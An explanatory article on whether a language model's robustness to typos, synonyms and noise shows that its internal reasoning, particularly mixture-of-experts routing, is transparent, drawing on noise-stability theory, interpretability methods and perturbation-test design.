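# Does robustness to input perturbations show that a model's internal reasoning is transparent?

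## What robustness, stable routing and transparency mean

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. It uses billions of arithmetic operations whose settings are learned in training, so its developers do not know in advance how it will reach a given answer. Robustness research tests whether a model's behaviour holds steady under perturbations, which are deliberate changes to the input, such as random noise, a typo or a synonym, that usually leave the meaning intact. Interpretability research examines whether a model is transparent, meaning that a person can follow what it computes, describe it correctly and use the description to predict what the model will do.

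Some papers treat robustness as a sign of transparency. The idea has a particular pull for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, in which a small router sends each token (a word or a piece of one) to a few of many sub-networks, the experts. The router's choices leave a record that researchers can read off. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, describe this record as "a clear and traceable computational pathway". If the pathway stays put while the wording changes, it is tempting to conclude that the model works by meaning and that the pathway explains how. Written out, the inference has four steps:

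1. The model's answer, or the route its input takes through the network, survives noise and synonyms.
2. So the internal process behind the answer is stable.
3. So that process follows the meaning of the input.
4. So a person can understand the process.

Robustness, stable routing and transparency each need separate evidence. Unchanged answers show that a model's outputs are stable, but only measurements inside the model can show that the process behind them is stable too. A stable process may track the input's meaning, or it may simply not react to much. To find out which, an experimenter has to change the meaning and see whether the process changes with it. Even a process that tracks meaning perfectly may be too large or complicated for anyone to understand.

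Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that many evaluations of explanations infer a model's reasoning from its answers. They call the assumption behind this inference the Prediction Assumption: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. They say the field relies on this assumption, but they don't defend it. They add that it is more useful for disproving an explanation than for proving one.

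Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, come close to inferring transparency from robustness. Their small language model, ProtoT, passes information between words through channels, each governed by a learned vector (a "prototype") that often matches a nameable concept. They took 3,500 pairs of sentences with the same meaning and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved between the two versions, with zero meaning no change. On synonyms, ProtoT scored 0.113 and a standard transformer 0.145. They conclude that ProtoT is robust and also "provides transparent pathways for analyzing where robustness arises". Yet Mamba, an architecture without prototypes, scored 0.013 on the same synonyms. If stability measured transparency, Mamba would be the most transparent model in the comparison, which they do not claim. Part of Mamba's stability looks like insensitivity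 to meaning, since it kept the same top prediction about 99% of the time when the researchers changed the negation in a sentence, against 81% for ProtoT.

Yordanov and colleagues also forced the original sentence's routing onto the reworded sentence. This should have removed most of the remaining difference between the outputs if shifts in routing had caused it, but for synonyms the average difference fell only from 0.113 to 0.109. Other experiments in the paper give better evidence that ProtoT is interpretable. In these, the researchers labelled prototypes and then disabled them. Disabling one they had linked to "female" cut the probability of the word "women" by up to 16.6%.

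### Robust in what respect, and to what

"The model is robust" is an incomplete sentence. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness as the relative stability of a target under interventions on a modifier. The target is the thing that should hold still, and the modifier is the thing the experimenter changes. A full claim also states a domain (the range of changes) and a tolerance (how much movement in the target still counts as stable). In symbols, a target *T* is robust to a modifier *M* over the domain *D*, with tolerance α, if

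*d*(*T*, *T* | do(*M*) = *m*) ≤ α for every *m* in *D*,

where do(*M*) = *m* means that someone sets the modifier to the value *m*, and *d* is a distance between the target before and after.

The words "for every" make this definition strict, because one failing synonym in the domain makes the claim false, whereas experiments usually report an average over many substitutions. The definition is also causal, so robustness holds trivially if the modifier has no effect on the target, as with a router whose choices don't depend on its input.

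Freiesleben and Grote discuss a model's performance, predictions and explanations as targets. They do not discuss internal routes, but a route can also be a target. The table pairs each of three targets with three common modifiers. An embedding, mentioned in the first modifier column, is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model.

| Target | Numerical noise on embeddings | Character noise | Synonym substitution |
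|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Small random shifts in the numbers leave the answer unchanged | A misspelt question gets the same answer as the clean one | Both wordings get the same answer |
| Internal route | The router picks the same experts for the shifted numbers | The misspelt word goes to the same experts, though it may split into different tokens | The synonym takes the original word's path through the experts |
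| Explanation | The words ranked as most important keep their ranking | The explanation does not start to cite the typo | The explanation gives the same grounds for both wordings |

These are nine separate claims. The modifiers differ in how closely they relate to meaning. Random noise on an embedding, for example, does not correspond to any rewording a person could make. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (Sun, Nittala and Burkholz, 2026) shows in a simplified linear model that an MoE can resist such noise because, when only the relevant expert is active, noise in the features that belong to other experts drops out. This is a good reason to expect stable outputs, whether or not anyone can say what each expert does. *BUSSARD* (2026) reports tests with both embedding noise and synonyms, and finds about 2% deviation across rates of synonym replacement, but the system detects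 unusual relationships between objects in scenes and is not a language model.

Character noise is closer to what users type. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes a careful way to test it, in which each altered question must keep its original numbers and correct answer, and the researchers grade it by the damage they measure rather than the damage they requested. Synonym substitution is often not the safest change, although it looks like it. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), where a language model marked students' answers, synonym substitution hurt reliability more than typos did. Some of the substitutions changed the meaning or broke the grammar, and in those cases a different mark may be correct.

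Robust predictions, stable routing and faithful explanations are also separate goals. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes a probe that replaces each token's preferred experts with middle-ranked ones and measures how much the model's predictions suffer. The training method aims to preserve prediction quality when the route changes, so success would not show that routing is stable. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists robustness and faithfulness as different properties of explanations. An explanation can stay the same across similar inputs and still misdescribe the model each time.

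### How a token reaches its experts

A language model splits text into tokens and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector on its own. A token's vector at any point in this process is its hidden state. After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

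An MoE model replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many experts and a router. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, give the usual form. The router multiplies the hidden state *h* by a weight matrix *P* that has one row per expert:

*g* = *Ph*.

The result *g* holds one score, or logit, for each expert. The router keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores and converts their scores into weights. The layer then outputs the weighted sum of what those experts compute from *h*. A token's expert path is the sequence of experts it passes through from layer to layer.

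Take the sentence "The firm closed its overseas offices, so the staff there lost their", which a model should continue with "jobs", and a variant with "foreign" in place of "overseas". The two words have different embeddings, so they enter the first layer as different vectors. Suppose that at some later layer they have become similar hidden states with only two numbers each (real ones have thousands), and that the layer has four experts. With made-up values the scores are:

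| Expert | Row of *P* | Score for "overseas", *h* = (2.0, 1.0) | Score for "foreign", *h* = (1.8, 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| C | (0.5, 0.9) | 1.90 | 2.07 |
| D | (−1, 0) | −2.00 | −1.80 |

If *k* = 2, both words go to experts A and C, so the route is stable if "route" means the set of selected experts, but it changes from A to C if "route" means only the top expert. A's weight also falls from about 52% to 43% under a softmax over the two selected experts' scores, which is the most common way to convert scores into weights.

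The top expert changed because A's lead over C was only 0.10. *Rethinking Sparse Mixture of Experts from a Unified Perspective* (2025) shows that if no score moves by more than δ, the top expert can change only when its lead is smaller than 2δ. Here the largest movement was 0.30, for expert B, so a lead of more than 0.60 would have kept A on top. Because the map from hidden states to scores is linear, similar hidden states tend to get similar experts, whatever made the states similar.

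Replacing "overseas" with "foreign" also affects the other words. Through attention, "offices", "lost" and "their" each take in a little information from "foreign" instead of "overseas", so their hidden states change and their routes may change too. The model may still rank "jobs" first. If it does, the answer is the same and the route is stable by one definition but not by another, even though the numbers the experts worked on have changed throughout.

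Two inputs can take the same route through a model and still be processed differently. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, split each hidden state into a part that affects the router's scores and a part that does not. The chosen experts process both parts, so a change confined to the second part gives them a different input without changing which experts are chosen in that layer.

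Routes in real models do partly reflect meaning. Ye and colleagues grouped about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens by their path through nine middle layers of the model gpt-oss-20b. One group contained "overseas" together with the Chinese words 海外 and 境外, which mean much the same but share no letters with it. This is suggestive, but it doesn't measure route consistency, which is the share of meaning-preserving changes that leave the route unchanged. The study started with shared paths and then looked for shared meanings, whereas measuring consistency requires starting with synonym pairs and counting how many take the same route.

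A high count would still need to be paired with route sensitivity, which is the share of relevant changes in meaning or task that alter the route. For example, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that the token "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank" had only about 14% of its experts in common at the first two routing stages and 33% at the third.

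### Three senses of transparency

Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he distinguished three senses of transparency.

- **Simulatability** applies to the whole model. A person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation to the prediction. Size matters more here than type: Lipton notes that a very large linear model or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.
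- **Decomposability** applies to the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a decision tree reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".
- **Algorithmic transparency** applies to the training method. For linear models one can prove that training converges to a unique solution. For deep networks there is no such guarantee.

Nobody can work through a modern language model by hand, so it can't meet Lipton's strict standard of simulatability. Meaningful expert paths would make the model partly decomposable, because they would give us a description of the router's choices but not of the arithmetic inside each expert. Input perturbations have no bearing on algorithmic transparency because they don't change the training method.

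Usage has since changed. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the senses as nested, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps Lipton's three terms but uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean that the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. On that reading, a language model with published weights nearly qualifies, even if no one understands it. Experiments with people also use a looser notion of simulatability, in which a participant sees an input and an explanation and tries to predict the model's output.

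### Faithful and plausible explanations

Lipton distinguished transparency from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a trained model without necessarily revealing how it works. Jacovi and Goldberg call such an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other, and they think the worst case may be one that is plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

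An explanation can also be useful without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answer.

Plausibility and faithfulness may still go together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between them on two datasets, but warns that the sample is small. The plausibility scores came from GPT-4o, so they reflect how convincing a language model rates the explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg would apply the same tests to architectures that promise interpretability by design, because they consider "inherently interpretable" a claim until someone verifies it. By that standard,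 a router's readable record needs verification as much as a written explanation does.

### Methods for looking inside

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour, such as choosing the right name to complete a sentence. A circuit is therefore a hypothesis about a mechanism, and it can be wrong or incomplete.

Activation patching is one way to test whether a component inside a model affects its output. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies internal values from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) measures this change as the difference in token probabilities between the original and patched runs. Unlike input perturbation, patching changes a chosen component directly, so a change in the output is evidence that the component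 matters.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's internal values as a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. Many of these features match recognisable concepts, but as Gao and colleagues point out, the rewriting introduces error. *RouterInterp* (2026) applies SAEs to routing. It finds the features that best predict when the router will pick an expert, collects text in which those features and the expert are both active, and describes the expert in words.

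A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. The computation that produces the answer may not depend on the content of these steps, even though they read like an account of the model's reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), robustness scores on logic problems reached 0.98 and higher after the experimenters inserted wrong steps. Such a score is equally consistent with a model that detected the error and recovered and a model whose answer never depended on the written step.

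## What stability can prove in principle

A model that ignores its input is perfectly robust. If it answers "yes" to every question, no typo, synonym or random noise can change its answer. Similarly, a router that sends every token to experts A and C has 100% route consistency, but its route sensitivity is zero and its routes carry no information about the text.

A constant model is robust without using the meaning of its input, but it is also very easy to understand, so it doesn't show that robustness and transparency are separate. Showing that requires one function that is easy to understand but fragile, and another that is robust but too complicated for a person to follow. Both exist, and a mathematical measure called noise stability lets us compare their robustness exactly.

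### Noise stability

Noise stability is simplest to define for Boolean functions, which take a string of bits and return a single bit. Write each bit as +1 or −1. Take a random string *x* and make a noisy copy *y* by flipping each bit independently with a small probability. The noise stability of a function *f* is the average of *f*(*x*)*f*(*y*). This product is +1 when the two outputs agree and −1 when they differ, so

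Stab(*f*) = 1 − 2 × (probability that the output changes).

A number ρ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of noise. Each bit flips with probability (1 − ρ)/2, so at ρ = 0.9 each bit has a 5% chance of flipping.

Some functions resist noise much better than others, and O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, give a formula that explains why. Every Boolean function equals exactly one sum of products of its input bits. The majority vote of three bits, for example, is

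½*x*₁ + ½*x*₂ + ½*x*₃ − ½*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃.

The number in front of each product is a Fourier coefficient, written *f̂*(*S*), where *S* is the set of bits in the product. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1, and

Stab(*f*) = Σ ρ^|*S*| × *f̂*(*S*)²,

where the sum runs over all sets *S* and |*S*| is the number of bits in the set. Flipping a bit reverses the sign of every product that contains it, so noise does the most damage to long products. In the three-bit vote, each squared coefficient is 0.25. At ρ = 0.9 the three single bits contribute 3 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.675 and the three-bit product contributes 0.25 × 0.729 = 0.182. The total is about 0.86, which means that the result of the vote changes about 7% of the time.

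Parity indicates whether the number of −1s in a string is even. It is the product of all the bits, so for 20 bits its noise stability is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The noise changes its output 44% of the time, which is close to chance. Yet one sentence describes parity completely, and anyone who can count the −1s can predict its output for any input.

A majority vote over many bits is far more stable. As the number of voters grows, its noise stability approaches 1 − (2/π) arccos ρ, which is about 0.71 at ρ = 0.9. O'Donnell and Tan derive this from the central limit theorem. With many voters, the vote totals before and after the noise behave like two normally distributed numbers with correlation ρ. The chance that such numbers have opposite signs is arccos(ρ)/π, or about 14% at ρ = 0.9.

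The derivation also holds when votes have unequal weights. If 5,001 voters have irregular weights, such as 1.37 for one and 0.82 for the next, with no weight large compared with the rest, the two totals still have correlation ρ, so the noise stability is still about 0.71. But this vote is not simulatable in Lipton's sense, because a person could not work through it in reasonable time. Even someone who knew the function was a weighted vote would need the full list of weights to predict a close result.

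Even extreme weights do not make a vote fragile. Peres proves in *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority* that if each bit flips with probability ε, the result of any weighted vote changes with probability at most 2√ε. With many voters and 5% noise, a sharper version of his bound limits this probability to about 18%, not far above the 14% for equal weights.

| Function | Noise stability at ρ = 0.9 | Chance that the output changes | What a person needs in order to predict it |
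|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0% | Nothing |
| Copy of one bit | 0.9 | 5% | The position of the bit |
| Majority of many bits | about 0.71 | 14% | A count |
| Vote with 5,001 irregular weights | about 0.71 | 14% | All 5,001 weights |
| Parity of 20 bits | about 0.12 | 44% | A count |

These examples use independent random bits, whereas the words in a sentence depend on each other. They still refute the general claims that robust functions are transparent and that transparent functions are robust, but they don't show whether the two properties tend to occur together in models that people train in practice.

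### When stability does imply simplicity

Very high stability forces a function to be simple. A function that returns +1 and −1 equally often, and so is not constant, can have a noise stability of at most ρ. Only a function that copies one input bit, or its opposite, reaches this maximum. O'Donnell and Tan also cite a theorem by Friedgut, Kalai and Naor which implies that a function close to the maximum must be close to a copy of one bit. At ρ = 0.9, for example, a stability of 0.899 means that single-bit terms account for at least 98.9% of the total squared weight. Such a function is easy to understand, but only because it ignores nearly all of its input, which a language model that has to combine many words cannot do.

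If no single bit has much influence on the output, the maximum stability falls to roughly that of majority. Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz proved this result, known as "Majority Is Stablest", in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*. *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012) shows that any low-influence function close to this maximum must be close to a weighted majority. So a near-maximal score would reveal the function's general form but not its weights, which are what make the vote with 5,001 irregular weights hard to follow.

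The best theoretical case for a link between robustness and transparency in language models comes from Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*. They propose noise stability as a measure of how simple a function a transformer has learned, and they write that simpler functions "are inherently more interpretable and robust". Earlier work mostly used average sensitivity, which measures the effect of changing one input at a time. Noise stability changes all the inputs at once, and it extends to numerical inputs such as embeddings. For these, the noisy copy is

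*Y* = ρ*X* + √(1 − ρ²) *Z*,

where *Z* is fresh random noise.

The kind of simplicity they have in mind is that most of the function's weight lies on products of few inputs. High stability guarantees this, as a short calculation shows. Let *W* be the share of the squared weight that lies on products of *T* or more inputs. Noise shrinks the contribution of those products to at most ρ^*T* of its original size, so with the total weight set to 1,

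*W* ≤ (1 − Stab) / (1 − ρ^*T*).

The paper's lemma makes the same point, but its printed version inverts the base of a logarithm, which would make the bound negative. Haris and colleagues use the result to estimate how much weight four models, including GPT-2 and BERT, place on products of 15 or more tokens in a 256-token input. Their bounds are 0.02 or lower.

This limits how many inputs interact in each term, but not the number of terms. With 256 inputs, there are about 2.8 million possible products of three. A weighted sum of 5,001 inputs contains no interactions, so by this measure it is about as simple as a non-constant function can be, but describing it still takes 5,001 numbers. The claim that simpler functions are more interpretable is plausible if "simple" means "short to describe". Haris and colleagues make that claim about a different kind of simplicity, and their experiments measure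 stability and training speed, not whether anyone can understand the models.

Another of their findings is more promising for interpretability. In GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B, between five and ten tokens out of 256 had far more influence on the output than the rest, which is few enough for a person to inspect. However, the most influential tokens were consistently the first and last in the sequence, so part of the pattern reflects position rather than meaning. Knowing which tokens matter is also only a start, because the model could combine them in many ways.

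One of their own experiments shows that a model can become less robust while learning a rule that is simple to describe. They trained a transformer on sparse parity, in which the answer is the parity of two or three secret bits among 10 to 100, and some of the training labels are wrong. The model's noise stability fell during training as it approached the correct function, which can be stated in one sentence.

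High stability can also mean that a model has learned the wrong rule. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on bit strings with some bits flipped at random, but kept the labels for the original strings. When the labels came from random functions of a few bits, the models typically failed on clean inputs while scoring close to the best possible accuracy on noisy ones.

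Suppose, for example, that the true rule is "yes if five particular bits are all 1, otherwise no", and noise flips each bit with probability 0.15. When all five bits are 1 in the noisy input, the probability that they were all originally 1 is 0.85⁵, or about 0.44. The best guess is therefore "no" even in this case, so the best predictor on noisy data always answers "no". It is right about 97% of the time and no perturbation changes its answer, but it retains nothing of the rule.

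Peters and colleagues argue that the best predictor on noisy data is usually less sensitive than the true rule, and that transformers' bias towards insensitive functions makes them more likely to learn that predictor instead. The transformers did learn sparse parities and majorities over an odd number of bits, for which the true rule is also the best predictor on noisy data.

### Networks that behave alike but compute differently

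Noise stability depends only on a function's outputs. If two networks give the same output for every input, they will get the same score on every robustness test of their answers, however differently they work inside. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed such pairs and developed a theory of which experiments can tell them apart.

Their theory concerns claims about a mechanism, such as "at most three units carry the answer". An experimenter has a set of possible actions, each of which sets some values in the network and records others. Whether the experimenter can establish the claim depends on a quantity called the information distance, *D*\*. It measures how much evidence each trial gives, on average, against the closest alternative mechanism for which the claim is false:

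*D*\*(θ) = max over *w* of min over θ′ of Σ *w*ₐ KL(*P*ₐ(θ) ‖ *P*ₐ(θ′)).

Here θ is the true mechanism, and θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that would make the claim false. The experimenter spends a share *w*ₐ of the trials on action *a*, and *P*ₐ(θ) is the distribution of results that *a* produces under θ. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log-odds evidence per trial for θ over θ′. The experimenter divides the trials to maximize the evidence against whichever alternative is hardest to rule out, and the result is that maximum.

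If *D*\* is zero, an experimenter who asserts the claim at most 5% of the time when it is false will also assert it at most 5% of the time when it is true, however many trials they run. If *D*\* is positive, they can establish the claim, but need at least log(1/α)/*D*\* trials on average, where α is the permitted error rate. With α = 0.05 and *D*\* = 0.1, this minimum is about 30 trials.

The first example from He and colleagues is a pair of small noisy networks. In one, each of four units reads the other three and switches on if an odd number of them are on. The input is the state of unit 1, and the output is its state two steps later. After one step, units 2, 3 and 4 each hold the parity of unit 1 and two of the others. At the next step, unit 1 combines these three values. Each of the other units' starting values appears twice and cancels out, leaving only the input. The other network is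 a chain that copies the input from unit 1 to unit 2 and then to unit 3. At the noise levels He and colleagues chose, both outputs match the input about 58% of the time.

The networks therefore have identical input–output behaviour at this delay, although the signal passes through every other unit in one and along a single path in the other. For claims about how they differ inside, *D*\* is zero for any experiment that only sets the input and reads the output at that point. Recording one interior unit distinguishes them, giving odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network after about 17 trials. Recording all four gives the same odds after about four trials.

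He and colleagues compare one internal property of the two networks, integrated information, which is 0.28 bits in the recurrent network and zero in the chain. Integrated information theory identifies this quantity with consciousness, and researchers dispute whether the theory is scientific. He and colleagues use the quantity as a test case because a system's behaviour does not determine its value, and their argument does not depend on the theory being right.

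Looking inside a system helps only if the experimenter records the relevant parts. When He and colleagues left one of four units unrecorded, networks whose integrated information differed by up to 1.13 bits produced identical one-step recordings. The largest possible value for a four-unit system is 1.21 bits, so identical recordings were compatible with almost the full range of values. An MoE model's expert path is also a partial recording, since it leaves out what the experts compute.

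The difference between behaviour and mechanism also appears in networks that weren't designed to behave identically. He et al. trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track the parity of a six-bit sequence. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. Since they give the same answers to all 64 possible sequences, flipping input bits affects their answers in the same way.

In each network, He and colleagues used activation patching to find the circuit, the smallest set of hidden units that made the output follow the copied values more than 90% of the time. The circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

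They found similar differences in language models. To choose the right name to complete a sentence, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads (the components that move information between tokens). Five models with the same architecture, trained by another group from different random starting points, needed two. All six were at least 98.9% accurate. Three larger models from one family all recalled capital cities with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the smallest circuit had exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and exactly three in the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models. He and colleagues could establish such claims because they intervened inside the models. Across seven instruction-tuned models, they certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using 32 to about 45,000 interventions for each.

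The circuit counts are good evidence that networks can give the same answers, and therefore be equally robust, while reaching those answers in different ways. But the counts depend on the 90% threshold, so two networks that differ only slightly can get different counts. One recurrent network's count dropped from four to three during training while its accuracy barely changed. A small circuit may also be hard to interpret, and even for one network, the data may fit more than one explanation.

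### Similar answers and similar reasoning

These examples challenge the Prediction Assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified. Its "if and only if" combines two claims about similar inputs: that similar reasoning leads to similar decisions, and that similar decisions come from similar reasoning.

Parity is a counterexample to the claim that similar reasoning leads to similar decisions. Flipping one of the 20 bits reverses the answer, but the procedure stays the same. One could reply that two inputs with different correct answers are not similar in the relevant sense. This reply is reasonable for synonym substitutions, which should leave the correct answer unchanged.

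Inferring stable reasoning from stable answers assumes that similar decisions come from similar reasoning. He and colleagues' networks contradict a related claim, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the Model Assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The networks do not directly refute the first claim, because it concerns one model on different inputs, whereas He and colleagues compare different models.

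But it is easy to combine the twin networks into a single model that also breaks the Prediction Assumption. An extra input bit selects which network handles the rest of the input, so changing that bit changes the mechanism but not the output probabilities. An MoE model could learn something similar, since its router can send two synonyms to different experts that happen to compute the same answer.

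This weakens the assumption even as a way to disprove explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg derive a test from this assumption: an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs. In the combined model, an accurate explanation has to change when the selecting bit changes, so it would fail the test, while a method that gave the same explanation for every input would pass.

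Even where the assumption holds and stable answers reflect a stable process, this does not make the model transparent. The constant model always performs the same computation and gives the same answer, but it uses nothing in its input, so its process has nothing to do with meaning. The vote with 5,001 irregular weights also goes through the same calculation every time, but a person cannot follow it.

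### How much a passed test should change a belief

A robustness test can provide evidence for a hypothesis that it cannot prove. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the model would be to pass if the hypothesis were false. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that before the test a researcher gives a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that a model's routes follow meanings a person could name. If the hypothesis is true, the routes will stay stable under synonym substitution with probability 0.9. If it is false, the probability is still 0.7, since a router that responds to grammar or position, or that hardly responds to anything, could also pass.

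By Bayes' rule, the probability of the hypothesis after a pass is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.74 ≈ 0.24.

After a failure it is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.02 / 0.26 ≈ 0.08.

Passing the test barely changes the researcher's belief, while failing it cuts the probability by more than half. Testing the answers of He and colleagues' twin networks would not change the researcher's belief at all, because the two networks would be equally likely to produce any given result.

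Testing more synonyms may add little. If the router is stable because it hardly responds to anything, it will also pass the next synonym test, so a second pass is weaker evidence than the first. A better test is one the model would probably fail if the hypothesis were false, such as a test of route sensitivity. Suppose the model would pass this test with probability 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. If the results of the synonym and sensitivity tests are independent given the hypothesis, passing both would raise the probability of the hypothesis from 0.2 to about 0.56.

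## Changing the input and watching answers and hidden states

In a perturbation test, an experimenter makes an altered copy of each question, runs the model on both versions and counts how often the answer changes. The test requires no access to the model's internals, so anyone can run it on a commercial model. But the result depends on which alterations the experimenter chose, whether they kept the question's meaning, how large they were and what counted as a changed answer.

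### Designing the test

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) took word problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths, and changed either the characters' names or the format of the numbers, so that "$5" became "5 dollars". This produced 341 pairs with different names and 336 with different number formats. Neither change affects the arithmetic, so a model that worked only from the meaning would answer both versions the same way. A model that passed this test could still fail on rephrased sentences or typos.

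It is easy to make sure a question keeps its meaning when only a name changes, but hard when the question is paraphrased. If 10% of the paraphrases in a test accidentally changed the correct answer, a perfect model would have a flip rate of 10% and look fragile, while a model that missed those changes would look robust. Researchers often have another language model check the rewrites. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, screened 746 rewritten questions from a test of logical reading this way. The screen approved 707, rejected 18 for changing the meaning and 10 for errors such as bad grammar, and left 11 uncertain. Hu and colleagues note that passing the AI screen does not certify that a rewrite means the same as the original.

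For typos and other character noise, researchers usually assume that people read the noisy text the same way as the clean text. But *Finite-context Indexing of Restricted Output Space for NLP Models Facing Noisy Input* (2023) reports that experts disagree about how much noise people can tolerate, so a test at a single noise level may include text that people misread. The paper therefore uses several noise levels.

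Comparing two kinds of change also requires matching their size. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) measured size by edit distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, scaled between 0 and 1. Their paraphrases averaged 0.480 and their formatting changes 0.078, so a raw comparison would partly measure how much text had changed. To correct for this, they sorted the altered questions into ten bins by edit distance and drew equal numbers of each kind from every bin.

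Edit distance is a rough guide to how severe a perturbation is, though. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, replaced the same tokens in a text with either random tokens or tokens chosen to make the model's predictions worse. The chosen tokens did more damage in all six models they tested.

A better control changes only the feature of interest. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They placed identical boxes on the images and varied only their contents. Boxes with text such as "Answer is X" changed the model's answer in 19.2% of trials, boxes with random characters in 6.4% and empty boxes in 4.3%. Most of the effect therefore comes from the meaning of the words.

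Researchers also define flips differently. Han and colleagues count a flip only if the model answers the original correctly and the altered version incorrectly, whereas Zhang and Guo count any departure from the model's original answer. Comparing overall accuracy can miss most changes of either kind. When Wani and colleagues shifted images slightly sideways, 694 of 27,944 trials went from right to wrong and 618 went from wrong to right. These changes affected 4.7% of trials, but accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points because most of them cancelled out. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy also hides changed predictions when irrelevant context is added to the input.

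Measured robustness also depends on whether one counts trials or images. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, made 27 slightly altered versions of each image. For one model, the answer changed in 7% of the trials, but 36% of the images had at least one change. The larger figure is closer to Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness, under which a single failure in the domain makes the claim false. If each trial had an independent 7% chance of a change, about 86% of the images would have had at least one, so the changes must be concentrated in a minority of fragile images.

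Many models choose their words partly at random, so an answer can change even when the input doesn't. Han and colleagues avoided this by always taking the most probable next token. The alternative is to measure the random variation and compare the effect of a perturbation with it. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) reports that presenting the same numbers to a GPT model as a table instead of text shifted the distribution of its responses by 0.145, on a scale from 0 to 1. The noise baseline was 0.069, so random variation alone could have explained a shift of about 0.07.

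### Answers that change with the wording

Han and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes often turned right answers into wrong ones. The table's last column shows how many of 60 such failures in each model they repaired by activation patching.

| Model | Flips, new names | Flips, new number formats | Flips, all 677 pairs | Repaired by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% | 3 of 60 |
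| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% | 0 of 60 |

Han and colleagues patched hidden states from the original problem into the altered version, one layer at a time, at the positions where the tokens differed. In Llama-3 this usually restored the right answer. They conclude that the effect of the new wording passes through a narrow part of Llama-3, where an experimenter can block it, but spreads widely through Mistral and Qwen.

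The models differ greatly, but the difference depends partly on the method. Patching requires the tokens of the two runs to line up, and "5 dollars" may not split into the same number of tokens as "$5". Some of the failures in Mistral and Qwen could therefore look more spread out than they are. Switching off the feed-forward network in a single layer corrected 29 of the 60 Qwen failures, so a change in one place can correct failures in that model too.

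Even in Llama-3, locating failures inside the model did not lead to a general fix. Han and colleagues averaged the differences between the hidden states for original and altered problems and used the average as a standard correction, which fixed only 27 of 222 failures.

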